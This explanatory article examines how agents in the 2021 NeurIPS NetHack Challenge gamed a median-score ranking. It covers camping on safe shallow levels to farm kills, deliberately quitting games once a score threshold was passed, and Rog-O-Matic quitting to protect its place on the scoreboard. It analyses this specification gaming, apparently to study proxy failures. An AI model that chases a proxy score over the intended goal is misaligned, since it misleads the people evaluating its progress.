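# How game-playing agents exploit a score: ending games early and staying on safe levels

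## NetHack and the 2021 competition for game-playing agents

In 2021 a group of AI researchers held a competition for agents, or computer programs, that play NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Many of the agents' characters starved. Some agents kept their characters on the first and safest floor of the dungeon, and some deliberately ended games once the score was high enough, even though they could have continued.

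The organisers and several of the competing teams described the event in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022). They found that the three highest-ranked agents starved to death in roughly 5 to 7 percent of their games, and that many more characters died of something else after fainting from hunger. The stated task was to win the game, but no agent came close, partly because of NetHack itself and partly because of how the organisers ranked the entries.

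### How NetHack works

NetHack is a single-player game of exploration and combat. Fans mostly play it in a text terminal, where letters and punctuation marks stand for walls, objects and monsters, and nothing moves until the player does. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) count more than 450 items and 580 types of monster. They illustrate how much a player has to know with the example of Medusa, whose island the character must get past. The water around the island rusts armour, ruins scrolls and may hide a kraken that drowns swimmers; a can of grease protects against all of these. Medusa's gaze kills the character unless the character covers its eyes with a towel or reflects the gaze with a mirror.

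To win NetHack, according to *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026), the character must descend to the lowest floor of the dungeon, take the Amulet of Yendor from the High Priest of Moloch and climb all the way back up. The character must then cross the Elemental Planes to the Astral Plane and offer the Amulet to the character's god at the right altar there. The god grants immortality in return, which is why players call a win an ascension. The dungeon has about 50 levels, and the character must also complete a quest and collect several special items along the way. According to Küttler and colleagues, a successful game by an expert usually lasts tens of thousands of turns, and an average successful game can easily last hundreds of thousands.

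NetHack generates most levels at random for each game, so an agent cannot memorize a route. It also cannot retry a fight that went badly. Death is permanent, and the next game starts at the top of a new dungeon with a new character.

Every character has a role, a starting class with its own abilities and equipment, and the roles differ greatly in strength. Barbarians, Monks, Samurai and Valkyries are easy to play. Healers, Rogues, Tourists and Wizards are hard to keep alive, and in the competition they often had lower median scores and much lower best scores.

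Characters also have to eat. A character that goes too many turns without food becomes hungry, then weak, and then begins to faint, which leaves it helpless when monsters attack. If it still doesn't eat, it starves. Characters can eat the corpses of monsters, though some are poisonous or rotten, and rations found in the dungeon. A fainting character can also pray, and its god may relieve the hunger, but praying too often angers the god, who may then kill the character.

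The word "level" has two meanings in NetHack. A dungeon level is a floor of the dungeon, and level 1 is the shallowest and safest. An experience level is a measure of the character's strength, and it rises as the character kills monsters. A character can gain experience levels without leaving dungeon level 1. Even strong characters in the competition rarely got far on either scale. About one in 20 of the winning agent's Valkyries reached dungeon level 10, and about one in 20 reached experience level 10, but usually in different games.

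### The software and the two kinds of agent

Research agents play NetHack through the NetHack Learning Environment (NLE), an interface that Küttler and colleagues built around NetHack 3.6.6 without changing its rules. At each step, the NLE gives the agent a 21 by 79 grid of symbols for the map, a row of numbers such as position, health, hunger and experience level, the latest message and the contents of the character's pack. The agent then chooses one action. In the competition, it could use the full keyboard of 113 actions, and even simple acts took several keystrokes. To throw a dagger, an agent had to press the throw key, then the dagger's letter in the pack, then a direction. An episode is one game, which ends when the character dies, the agent quits or the game is cut off.

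NetHack runs very fast because it draws only text. Facebook AI's *Launching the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021* (2021) reported a training speed of more than 1.2 billion steps a day on two graphics processors. That speed made it practical for a competition to test its entries on hundreds of thousands of games.

A symbolic agent plays by rules that its programmers wrote, and the top symbolic entries often ran to many thousands of lines of code. The winner, AutoAscend, was a symbolic agent. Under its rules for eating, the character eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none, it eats rations from its pack once it is hungry. If it is already fainting, it prays, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer. Other rules interrupt exploring to fight when a monster appears, and interrupt fighting for emergency healing. In a fight, the program assigns a priority to each of 34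 possible actions (moving, striking, shooting or zapping a wand in any of eight directions, plus waiting and writing a protective word on the floor) and takes the one with the highest priority.

A neural agent relies substantially on a trained neural network. Its designers usually train the network by reinforcement learning. The network plays for millions or billions of steps, receives a numerical reward for certain events, and is adjusted so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The team from the company Kakao Brain trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps. It used separate networks for Healers, Rangers, Rogues, Tourists and Wizards, each with rewards tailored to the role, and one general network for the other roles.

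Hybrids also count as neural agents here. In RAPH, the best neural entry, a trained network took over when a monster came near, and hand-written code handled everything else, including exploring and eating. This mix makes their behaviour harder to interpret. If a symbolic agent never leaves the first floor, its programmers either wrote a rule that keeps it there or didn't write one that would send it down. A purely neural agent may have learned the same habit in training, and a hybrid may have got it from its code or its training.

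### The competition and its ranking rule

The NetHack Challenge was part of NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. Facebook AI Research organised it with the competition platform AIcrowd and researchers at Oxford, University College London and New York University. Over 144 days, 483 entrants registered and made 631 submissions. They could build and train their agents however they liked, and competed for $20,000 in prizes across four tracks for the best agent: overall, neural, symbolic, and from an academic or independent team.

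In the development phase, which ran from June to mid-October, the organisers tested each submission on 512 games. The top 15 entries in each track qualified for the test phase in the second half of October, when each team could enter up to three submissions. Each submission played 4,096 games, enough that luck had little effect on the typical score.

The organisers' version of the NLE also rotated role, race, alignment and gender from game to game, whereas the NLE's earlier scoring task had used a specific character. Hambro and colleagues wanted general agents, and the rotation prevented entrants from playing only Valkyries. A large share of every agent's games therefore began with a weak character.

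The agent's code and the game ran in separate sealed software containers, which exchanged only observations and actions. Hambro and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that participants could not hack the game or the scores. An agent could therefore improve its ranking only by pressing keys that any player may press, including those for NetHack's quit command.

The organisers ranked the agents first by number of ascensions. They broke ties by the median in-game score across each agent's games, and any remaining ties by the mean. The in-game score consists of the points that NetHack awards, mainly for kills, depth reached and gold. No agent ascended, so all of them tied at zero and the median settled the ranking.

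On the competition's overview page, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, the organisers told entrants that it was possible no agent would win the game, and that the median score would then decide the result. At the launch, Facebook AI had called a high score, rather than a win, "the more likely scenario", and had encouraged but not required entrants to build the scoring rule into their agents' training. A team that aimed for a high median score broke no rule and was arguably following the organisers' advice.

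The in-game score served here as a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about. Küttler and colleagues would consider the NLE solved once agents could ascend ten times in a row with random characters in unfamiliar dungeons, which they thought was out of reach for the foreseeable future. Until then, they had recommended a year earlier, the score could serve as "a sensible proxy for incremental progress". They doubted that maximising it would be enough to win the game, and they knew that expert players can ascend while keeping their scores as low as possible. When a proxy goes wrong, researchers often call it specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective without achieving what its designers intended.

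### The results of 2021

AutoAscend won with a median of about 5,300 points, nearly three times RAPH's. Symbolic agents took the first three places overall and neural agents the next three. According to the organisers' results post for the NetHack Challenge, both winning symbolic teams had planned to enter the neural track but switched after finding that hand-written rules scaled much better. Neural agents still improved, and the best had a median almost five times that of the 2020 baseline, the reference agent that came with the NLE.

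In the development phase, 28 entrants beat the competition's official baseline. Seventeen went through to the test phase, and only eight of those beat the baseline by a third or more.

A score of 5,300 is poor for a human player. Hambro and colleagues rate it just above a beginner's, and the average in a sample of 20,000 winning games by people was 6.98 million. Some of the agents' games went far better than the median, with a few characters descending more than 20 levels and scoring over 100,000 points. Still, no agent ascended in over half a million test games. Ryan and colleagues describe two bots that had ascended before the competition, but both played an earlier version of NetHack, and one won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, a method that no longer works. The 2021 results no longer reflect what agents can do. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's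 language model GPT-6 Astra ascended with a Valkyrie in September 2026, on its third attempt.

Most games in 2021 ended in the early part of the dungeon. Many entrants had chosen to "camp" there, as the organisers put it, by having their agents stay on shallow levels and kill monsters for points instead of descending. The organisers thought camping had undoubtedly helped weak roles such as the Tourist and the Healer, but would never win the game. They had doubts about the in-game score but still defended the median, because it favours agents that play reasonably well with any character.

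## What the score and the median rewarded

In 2021, the organisers ranked each agent by the median of the scores NetHack computed for its games. At the depths the agents reached, kills added much more to the score than descending did. Because the ranking used the median, the size of an agent's best scores did not affect its place.

### How NetHack computes the score

NetHack keeps a running score during play and adds to it when the game ends. Nearly all the points during play come from killing monsters. Each kill gives the character experience points, which also raise its experience level, and the score rises by four times the experience points gained, according to Fandom's NetHack wiki. There are also a few small bonuses, such as 10 points for identifying a potion by drinking it and a couple of hundred or more for the first major consultation with the Oracle, who sells advice deeper in the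 dungeon.

The remaining terms are in the function that NetHack runs at the end of a game. DragonFly BSD, an operating system project, hosts a copy of the source code for version 3.6.6, the one the competition used. The function adds the following:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Gold | 1 per coin gained since the start, less 10% if the character died |
| Depth | 50 for each dungeon level below the first, down to the deepest one reached |
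| Great depth | a further 1,000 for each dungeon level from 21 to 30 |
| Ascension | the total so far doubles, if the character kept its original alignment |
| Valuables | after an ascension or an escape from the dungeon only: gems, amulets, artifacts and the health of accompanying pets |

For a character that dies, which is how most games of NetHack end, the score is therefore

score = 4E + B + 0.9G + 50(D − 1) + 1,000 × (levels reached from 21 to 30)

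where E is the experience earned from kills, B the small bonuses, G the gold gained and D the deepest dungeon level reached.

The game's manual, in the chapter that appears online as Classici Stranieri's *Scoring*, explains the 10 percent deduction with a story in which the guild hears about only 90 percent of a dead adventurer's gold, while an adventurer who quits gets away with all of it. Dying deducts nothing else from the score. A character that dies on dungeon level 5 keeps every point it earned for kills and depth, so dying mainly hurts the score by preventing the character from earning more points.

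### Four new floors or fifty jackals

The experience for a kill depends mostly on the monster's level. The formula on the NetHack Wiki's *Experience points* page is 1 plus the square of that level, plus bonuses for speed, armour and dangerous attacks. Without bonuses, killing a level-0 monster such as a jackal gives 1 experience point, which adds 4 points to the score. A level-1 monster adds 8 points to the score, a level-2 monster 20, a level-3 monster 40 and a level-4 monster 68.

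A character that walks down from dungeon level 1 to dungeon level 5 earns 200 points, 50 for each new floor. A character that stays on dungeon level 1 can earn the same 200 points by killing 50 jackals, ten level-2 monsters, or five level-3 monsters. Killing a single level-4 monster earns more than reaching a new floor.

The character on level 1 also doesn't run out of monsters. In the ordinary part of the dungeon, the game has a 1 in 70 chance of creating a new monster each turn, wherever the character is, according to the NetHack Wiki's *Monster creation* page. Over 7,000 turns, that makes about 100 monsters. If the character kills them all and they average level 2, it earns 2,000 points, as much as it would for reaching 40 new floors, not counting the bonus for great depth. The character can keep earning points by killing new monsters, but it earns points for reaching each floor only once.

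A character that stays on one floor can even earn more points per kill as it gains experience. NetHack chooses random monsters whose difficulty is at most the average of the floor's difficulty and the character's experience level. On dungeon level 1, a new character meets monsters of difficulty 1, but at experience level 9 it can meet monsters of difficulty 5. Difficulty roughly tracks the monster's level, and killing a level-5 monster earns at least 104 points, about as many as reaching two new floors.

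This supply has a loose limit. According to the *Extinctionist FAQ*, a guide for players who try to wipe out every species, the game stops randomly generating a species once 120 of its members have been born. At one new monster every 70 turns, reaching that limit would take about 8,400 turns even if every new monster belonged to the same species.

The team behind RAPH wrote in the report by Hambro and colleagues that fighting monsters accounts for the bulk of the in-game score. In an earlier version of the game, a character reached experience level 8 at 1,280 experience points, according to the code in the NetHack Wiki's *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/exper.c*. A character that earned them all from kills would have 5,120 points, close to AutoAscend's winning median of about 5,300, and could do this without leaving the first floor. Reaching dungeon level 20, deeper than almost any agent went, would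 earn it 950 points for depth.

The score can favour either going deeper or staying near the surface, depending on how strong the character is. The points for a kill grow with the square of the monster's level, so a level-10 monster is worth at least 604 points, and monsters like that appear mostly in deeper parts of the dungeon. A character strong enough to beat them, as a Valkyrie can be, will score faster by going down. A weak character, such as a Tourist, would probably die after a few such fights, so it may score more in total on the safer floors.

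### Would a perfect score maximiser ever win?

ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* argues that an agent that maximised the score perfectly would never win. Monsters spawn endlessly on every floor, so there is always more score to collect, and winning ends the game. The post presents this as perhaps the most damning objection to the score as a measure of progress.

The premise is not quite accurate if taken literally. Random generation eventually stops because each species has a limit of 120, but monsters that come back from the dead can still be killed for points. The experience for killing revived monsters shrinks with repetition but never falls below 1 point per kill, so a character could keep adding 4 points to the score each time. The score also has a ceiling, since the code refuses to add points beyond the largest number it can store. Fandom's wiki records that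 a player called Berry reached it, ascending with 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 points during Junethack, a yearly tournament. At that ceiling, an agent maximising its score could win the game without giving up any further points from killing monsters.

The doubling at ascension is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose an agent can win at any time and has unlimited time. If it wins now, it doubles its current score, but if it collects another thousand points first, it doubles those as well. Waiting longer is always better, but an agent that waits forever never gets the doubling. So below the ceiling there is no best plan, because for every plan that ends in a win, there is another that wins later and scores more. The conclusion that the agent never wins follows only if it keeps choosing to wait.

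With a step limit, however, an agent that can win quickly enough scores more by winning. Suppose the agent may take H steps and earns r points per step by killing monsters. Suppose also that a win takes n steps, during which, for simplicity, it earns nothing. If it spends the whole game killing monsters, it scores rH. If it kills monsters until n steps remain and then wins, its doubled score is 2r(H − n). The second plan is better whenever n is less than half of H. AIcrowd's published rules limited a game in the competition to 1,000,000 steps or 30 minutes, whichever came first. If we ignore the time limit, a perfect score maximiser that could win in fewer than 500,000 steps would do so, but as late as possible.

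It wouldn't need to be sure of succeeding. A failed attempt at the end of the game lowers the score only slightly, because a dead character keeps its points apart from a tenth of its gold. If the attempt takes 100,000 of the million steps, it raises the expected score when its chance of success exceeds one in nine. The agents of 2021 had no realistic chance of winning, so the doubling could not affect their play.

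Discounting brings the original conclusion back for many trained agents. Designers who use reinforcement learning usually make later rewards count for less, by multiplying a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1, often 0.99 or 0.999. This keeps the total finite even in an endless game, so a best plan exists. But a win lies tens of thousands of steps away, and at that distance the bonus may be worth almost nothing. Take the same agent, assume that its training reward includes the doubling, and let a win take 50,000 steps. The agent should stop killing monsters and go for the win once its score has reached

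r × [1 / ((1 − γ)γ^50,000) + γ / (1 − γ)]

With γ at 0.99999, the agent starts trying to win after about 265,000 steps. At 0.9999, it needs about 1.5 million steps, more than the competition allowed. At 0.999, it needs more than 10^24 steps, so in practice it never tries to win.

So the claim in ICLR Blogposts holds for an agent that discounts the future at an ordinary rate, mainly because the win is too far off to matter. It fails for a perfect player with a step limit and no discounting. The claim also concerns agents that maximise the score, whereas the competition ranked agents by ascensions first, so a perfect agent under that ranking would have won every game it could. But in 2021 the score decided the ranking among agents that could not win, and at their level of play more points did not necessarily mean more progress.

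### The organisers' case for the score

The organisers argued that a high score generally corresponds to good play. Hambro and colleagues support this by reporting that human wins in their sample averaged 6.98 million points, while a player needs at least 12,200 to ascend. Küttler and colleagues had found that winning scores were also high on a public NetHack server, ranging from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions for version 3.6.

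The minimum of 12,200 points comes entirely from depth, with nothing from kills or gold. To win, a character must reach the Sanctum, the floor where the Amulet is, which is never shallower than dungeon level 45. Reaching level 45 earns 50 points for each of 44 new floors, or 2,200, plus the full 10,000 for great depth.

Fandom's wiki gives the lowest possible winning score as 24,400, exactly twice as much, because it includes the doubling for ascending. According to the NetHack Wiki's *Ascension* page, since version 3.6.0 a character that wins after permanently changing its alignment (its allegiance to law, neutrality or chaos) no longer gets this bonus. A player called Yeti won with exactly 24,400 points in a 2014 tournament, before that change.

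Yeti's game is part of a small tradition of deliberately low-scoring wins, which the organisers mentioned as an exception. Fandom's wiki advises players who attempt such wins to play as pacifists, avoid consulting the Oracle, identify items in ways that earn no points, and drop their gold, gems and artifacts before offering the Amulet.

Avoiding kills can also be a practical strategy, because the difficulty of new monsters depends partly on the character's experience level. A character that kills a lot will meet more dangerous monsters on every floor. Küttler and colleagues mention that human players are known to put off gaining experience levels early in the game for this reason. In such cases, a choice that raises the score can lower the chance of winning.

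Also, the two numbers show only that winners tend to score highly. For the score to work as a proxy, agents with higher scores must also be closer to winning, including in the range where the agents played. There is little evidence for this in the competition results. One in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000 points, and a few characters passed 100,000. Those scores are well above Yeti's, but none of the characters came close to winning. At the low end, medians of 1,000 and 5,000 differ by 4,000 points, which an agent can earn on the first few floors.

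Players distinguished winning from scoring highly long before researchers did. NetBSD's copy of the manual for Hack, NetHack's predecessor, explains how to win the game "as opposed to merely playing to beat other people's high scores". NetHack players later devised a ranking that counts wins across roles because score, according to the NetHack Wiki's *Z-score* page, "is not a reliable measure of ability".

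Still, the organisers needed something other than wins to separate the entries. The score distinguished agents that could fight, eat and stay alive from agents that could not, and it required no new code. It was a reasonable way to rank weak players, but it became a worse one as teams began to design their agents around it.

### What the median added

The organisers took the middle value of an agent's 4,096 test scores as its median. Half of the scores lie above the median, and how far above does not affect it.

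Suppose an agent plays five games and scores 500, 1,000, 2,000, 8,000 and 30,000. Its median is 2,000 and its mean is 8,300. If its programmers raise the best score from 30,000 to 60,000, the mean jumps to 14,300 and the median stays at 2,000. If they instead raise the second-worst score from 1,000 to 3,000, the mean rises only to 8,700, but the median rises to 3,000 because that score has moved from below the median to above it. Raising the worst score from 500 to 900 doesn't change the median, because that score is still below it.

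In the competition, a disproportionate share of the games below the median were played with weak roles. Küttler and colleagues had already found a wide gap between roles when they trained their 2020 baseline on four characters separately. With the same method and amount of training, the agents averaged 748 points with a Monk, 573 with a Valkyrie, 314 with a Wizard and 11 with a Tourist. One of the teams released a better baseline during the competition, but it also scored low with Tourists, Healers and Wizards, which need more complicated play than walking up to monsters and hitting them.

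The median gave little reward for very high scores, as AutoAscend's Valkyrie games show. NetHack has thirteen roles, including Valkyrie. If each came up equally often, AutoAscend played about 315 of its 4,096 test games as a Valkyrie, and about 16 of those ended with more than 30,000 points. If those 16 games had ended at 6,000 points instead, AutoAscend's median would have been the same.

No team could win with strong characters alone, however. The four easy roles would make up about 31 percent of the games. Even if an agent beat a target score in all of those, it would also have to beat it in more than a quarter of its games with the other nine roles for its median to reach the target. In practice it would need more, since many Valkyries also die early.

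Hambro and colleagues write that the entrants were "heavily incentivised to focus on their below-average characters", and the entries support this. Kakao Brain trained separate networks for five roles, four of which the organisers list as hard. AutoAscend's programmers reported that their rules for eating brought a significant improvement, especially for roles not built for combat. These are improvements in play by any standard.

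Agents could also raise their median in ways that had less to do with playing well. They had a reason to camp on the shallow floors, because a weak character may be more likely to reach a respectable score if it never leaves them. Once a game was safely above the expected median, more points didn't improve the ranking, so an agent had a reason to stop playing.

The median alone gives no reason to avoid going deeper in such a game, though. Once a character has passed the threshold, it can go down the stairs and die there, and its agent loses nothing except perhaps some gold. A team that cared about winning could have let its successful characters explore without lowering its median score. Because the median made the teams indifferent to what happened in the upper half of their games, other pressures, such as the limits on running time, could decide how those games went.

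In 2020, Küttler and colleagues had recommended using the average score over 1,000 games instead. An average would have given teams a reason to keep improving their best games. But NetHack scores are so uneven that a handful of lucky games played as a Valkyrie can outweigh hundreds played as a Tourist. The choice of measure also affected how large the differences between entries looked. The symbolic agents led the neural ones nearly threefold by median score and fivefold by single best game.

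The NetHack Challenge organisers nevertheless defended the median after the competition, as an incentive to build robust, general agents.

That defence is only partly right, because a median ignores the size of failures as well as the size of successes. An agent that scored nothing with six of the thirteen roles could still have a high median if it did well enough with the other seven. The median did prevent agents from relying on a few spectacular games. The organisers could have rewarded agents that play well with every role by computing a median for each role and ranking the agents by their lowest median, or by the average of all thirteen.

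## Ending a game early once the score is high enough

A median does not depend on how far the better scores lie above it, so a team in 2021 gained nothing when a character kept scoring after a good start. Playing on did no harm as long as the agent had time to spare, but the organisers limited the running time of the whole evaluation, so half an hour spent on one excellent game left half an hour less for the rest.

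### The limits on running time

AIcrowd limited both single games and the evaluation as a whole. Besides the cap of 1,000,000 steps or 30 minutes per game, its software ended a game if the agent took more than 300 seconds over one action, or if the score had not passed 1,000 after 50,000 steps. The starter kit for entrants, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021*, mentions a further cut-off after 10,000 steps in which the in-game clock did not advance. Keystrokes in menus count as steps but take no game time, so this limit caught agents stuck in a menu. Hambro and colleagues report that one of the neural baselines often got stuck exploring menus during training.

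According to AIcrowd's rules, a game kept its score if the software cut it off, so teams had no reason to make an agent quit just because a game was nearing one of these limits.

All of an agent's games shared the time limit on the whole evaluation. In the test phase, an agent had to play 4,096 games in under 24 hours. If it played them one after another, it had about 21 seconds for each, and just 48 games that ran for the full 30 minutes would use up the entire day. Playing every game to the step limit would have taken 4.1 billion steps. At the training speed Facebook AI had announced at the launch, that many steps would take more than three days on two graphics processors, and each entry ran on a machine with one.

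Agents could play games in parallel, however. In the development phase, according to the starter kit, AIcrowd ran four copies of each entry at once, and each copy had 30 minutes to finish 128 games, or about 14 seconds per game. The competition's overview page listed a limit of two hours for the same 512 games, which is the four copies' combined running time. Neither the rules nor the organisers' report gives the number of copies for the test phase. If there were again four, and each had the full 24 hours, an agent had about 84 seconds per game.

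The starter kit also contained code for playing games in batches, where the agent receives observations from many games at once and returns an action for each. Batches help neural networks most, since a graphics processor can handle many observations almost as quickly as one. A program that works through thousands of lines of rules for each game gains less, and it had four processor cores to run on. So 21 seconds is only a rough guide, and the real allowance depended on how well a team had organised its code. Playing games in parallel allows more time for each, but a long game still takes up computing power that other games could use.

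AIcrowd described the limits as "generous bounds to prevent abuse" and did not intend them to force agents to be efficient. They were probably generous for agents whose characters died quickly, but may not have been for slow agents whose characters survived a long time. An agent that averaged 50,000 steps per game would have had to play about 2,400 steps per second to finish in a day.

The risk to a team of running out of time depended on how the organisers treated unplayed games. Hambro and colleagues mention that their records may contain fewer games for agents that could not complete all 4,096, but they do not explain how the ranking treated the missing ones. AIcrowd's rule that an assessment "must run in under 24hr" could mean that an unfinished evaluation did not count. The organisers could also have counted each missing game as zero, or taken the median of the games the agent did finish.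 Slow play could ruin a good entry under either of the first two rules, but a team would have had little reason to hurry under the third, because the median of 3,000 games is nearly as reliable as the median of 4,096.

### When stopping pays

Suppose an agent has 100 minutes to play ten games, one after another, and every unplayed game scores zero. Six of its characters are strong and each reach 5,000 points in 10 minutes. The other four each die after 5 minutes with 1,000 points.

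If the agent stops each strong game at 5,000 points, it finishes all ten games in 80 minutes, with a median of 5,000 and a mean of 3,400. Suppose it instead lets two of the strong characters play for 40 minutes each, and both reach 30,000 points. The remaining 20 minutes are just enough for the four weak characters, so the other four strong characters never play. The mean rises to 6,400, but the median falls to 1,000.

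The agent could not save its median by using those last 20 minutes differently. If it played two more strong characters to 5,000 points, six games would remain unplayed and the median would be zero.

The first plan isn't the best, though, because it leaves 20 minutes unused. The agent could give each of the six strong characters another 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If points come at a steady rate between the tenth minute and the fortieth, each would finish with about 7,800.

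| Plan | Minutes used | Games played | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 5,000 points | 80 | 10 | 5,000 | 3,400 |
| Play two strong characters to 30,000 | 100 | 6 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| Stop at about 7,800 points | 100 | 10 | about 7,800 | about 5,100 |

An agent ranked by its mean should choose the second of these plans, and an agent ranked by its median should choose the third.

The same reasoning works for any number of games. Let N be the number of games and C the total playing time available, counting all parallel copies. For a stopping score s, let p(s) be the share of games in which the character reaches s before it dies, and let τ(s) be the average time per game if the agent stops at s. The agent can secure a median of at least s if

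p(s) ≥ 1/2 and N × τ(s) ≤ C

The best stopping score is the highest s that meets both conditions. As s rises, fewer characters reach it and the average game takes longer. If p(s) drops below one half first, the agent is limited by its skill. It will finish with time to spare, so stopping early doesn't help. If the time runs out first, the agent should stop each game at s, because playing on uses time that another game might need to reach s.

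If the agent leaves a share u of its games unplayed and each counts as zero, the first condition becomes p(s) ≥ 1/(2(1 − u)), where p(s) now refers only to the games it plays. If a tenth of the games are unplayed, about 56 percent of the rest have to reach the stopping score.

Teams could estimate these quantities before the final test by running as many games as they liked on their own machines. In the development phase, they could also submit an agent once a day and see its score over 512 games. They had good reason to set the stopping score a little too high rather than too low. Suppose an agent would have a median score of 5,000 without stopping early. Making it stop at 4,000 lowers its median to about 4,000, while making it stop at 6,000 only wastes some time.

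A more elaborate program could do better than one that stops at a fixed score. It could keep playing its good games near the end of the evaluation, when few others remain. It could also pause a promising game and play the others first, but the limit of 300 seconds per action would have ruled out a long pause.

The organisers ranked agents by ascensions first and the median second, so stopping early made sense only for agents with practically no chance of winning. Suppose an agent stopped about 2,000 of its 4,096 games, and each had a one-in-2,000 chance of ending in an ascension if played on. The agent would have had about a 63 percent chance of at least one ascension if it had continued them all, and that would have put it ahead of every agent without one. A team that stopped its games must have thought its chances were far lower than that, or that it didn't have enough time to play the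 games out. This was a safe assumption given how agents played in 2021.

### What the "quit" figures show

Hambro and colleagues write that they "sometimes saw" agents end episodes once they passed a certain score "so as not to run down the clock". They point to evidence of this in the score plots of RAPH, the first-placed neural agent, and of the second-placed symbolic agent.

An agent that stops at a fixed score will have many results just above that score and few far beyond it, so this behaviour can be visible in its scores. Stopping early lowers the scores of its strong roles most. A Valkyrie that might have gone on to 30,000 points ends up with about the same score as a Tourist that only just reached the threshold.

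The organisers also counted how games ended. Their list of the characters' causes of death includes "quit", which was the most common entry for five of the eight finalists.

| Agent | Games that ended in "quit" | Early termination visible in the scores, according to the organisers |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend (symbolic, 1st) | 34% | not mentioned |
| Symbolic, 2nd | 44% | yes |
| Symbolic, 3rd | 16% | not mentioned |
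| Symbolic, 4th | 5% at most | not mentioned |
| RAPH (neural, 1st) | 46% | yes |
| Neural, 2nd | 11% | not mentioned |
| Neural, 3rd | 5% at most | not mentioned |
| Neural, 4th | 3% at most | not mentioned |

For the three agents marked "at most", quitting was not among the four most common entries, so its share cannot be larger than the fourth entry's.

The two agents that the organisers singled out have the highest shares, which supports the organisers' interpretation, and the size of the shares fits it too. If all of RAPH's quits were deliberate and happened at one fixed score, then 46 percent of its games reached that score, and its median was slightly below it. The same applies to the second symbolic agent, with 44 percent. A team that wanted to save time without lowering its median would set the stopping score slightly above the median. However, the figures pool up to three submissions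 per team, and these may have had different stopping scores or none.

AutoAscend, which has the third-highest share, is harder to explain. One in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000 points, nearly six times its median. It could not have reached those scores if it had stopped every game at a fixed score near the median. Its programmers described its strategies in some detail, including how it solves Sokoban's boulder puzzles and dips long swords into fountains to obtain Excalibur, but they mention no rule for stopping. Something other than a score threshold probably accounts for most of its quits.

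There are several possible reasons why these games ended by quitting. The evaluation software may have quit games that reached a limit, in which case the records would contain the same word for a cut-off as for an agent's own decision. AutoAscend may have stopped games after a certain time instead of at a certain score, so a strong character could score highly before time ran out. A rule-based program may also quit when it runs into an error or finds no rule that applies. Finally, an agent can quit just before its character dies to avoid losing a tenth of its gold.

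These explanations apply to the other agents too, so the 44 and 46 percent are best read as upper limits on how often those agents quit games at a target score. Separating the explanations would require the score, step count and running time of each game that ended in "quit", but the organisers' report gives only the overall shares. Deliberate stops would cluster at one score, while cut-offs would cluster at 30 minutes, at a million steps, or at 50,000 steps with a score below 1,000.

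RAPH's neural network could not have learned to quit at a good score, even if its training had rewarded that, because quitting was not one of its nineteen actions. Eight actions were for moving or striking, eight for shooting or throwing, and one each for waiting, praying and writing the protective word "Elbereth" on the floor. If RAPH stopped its games on purpose, its programmers wrote the rule by hand. Their short published outline of the program contains no such rule, but it leaves out the details of the hand-written skills.

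### Rog-O-Matic and the scoreboard

Programs that played dungeon games were quitting for the sake of the score almost forty years earlier. Rogue, the basis for Hack and NetHack, also sends the player to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, which is on the 26th level. Andrew Appel and Guy Jacobson of Carnegie Mellon University began writing a program to play Rogue in October 1981, and Michael Mauldin and Leonard Hamey joined them the next year. By 1983 their program, Rog-O-Matic, had 12,000 lines of code, about 3,000 more than the game itself.

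The player's score in Rogue is the gold collected, plus bonuses for retrieving the amulet. Mauldin, Jacobson and colleagues (1983) explain in *Rog-O-Matic* that a player who is killed loses ten percent of the gold, so it is sometimes better to quit than to fight to the death. The scoring code in Berkeley's version of Rogue (*score.c*) deducts this ten percent at the end of the game unless the player has quit.

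Mauldin and colleagues illustrate this with the final position of Rog-O-Matic's best game against version 5.2 of Rogue. The program had found the amulet and was returning to the surface. On level 25, with 25 of its 77 hit points left, it met a monster called an umber hulk and was about to quit because it faced certain death. It had 7,730 pieces of gold, which the researchers report as its final score. Dying would have reduced that score to 6,957.

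A later version of the program could also take the scoreboard into account. The source code in *Rog-O-Matic XIV (part 05 of 10)* (Mauldin, 1985) has a setting called "quitat", with the comment "Score to beat, quit if within 10% more". The user could supply this number when starting the program, which then displayed it in its greeting.

The ten percent in the comment matches Rogue's deduction for dying. Suppose the score to beat is 5,000. With 5,300 pieces of gold, a player who quits beats it, but a player who dies is left with 4,770 and does not. With 5,600, even a player who dies keeps 5,040 and still beats the score. Quitting therefore protects a place on the scoreboard only while the player's gold is between the score to beat and about 11 percent more, or

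S < G < S/0.9

where S is the score to beat and G the player's gold. The deduction is thus very likely the reason for the setting, and saving time has nothing to do with it. The main file of the program only reads and displays the number, so it does not settle whether the program quit as soon as it came within this range or only when it was about to die. The game with the umber hulk makes the second more plausible, because a program that always quit on passing the score to beat would rarely beat it by much.

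Rog-O-Matic's reason for quitting hardly applied to the agents of 2021. NetHack makes the same deduction, but most of its points come from kills rather than gold. A character with 500 pieces of gold saves 50 points by quitting, the same number it would earn by walking down one flight of stairs. That is too little to explain why a team would end nearly half its games. Rog-O-Matic also gave up much less by quitting. In the one game that Mauldin and colleagues describe, its character was about to die anyway, whereas an agent that stops at a target score may give up a healthy character.

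The researchers also used the median to compare Rog-O-Matic with 15 of the university's best players between January 1 and February 21, 1983, and the program's was the highest. The conference version of their report, *Rog-O-Matic* (Mauldin, Jacobson and colleagues, 1984), adds that the program's best score was only the seventh highest. The researchers had noted in 1983 that it was particularly good at playing out marginal games, which people often abandon. Those people were quitting the wrong games for a high median, because playing on can raise the median only when the game's score is still low.

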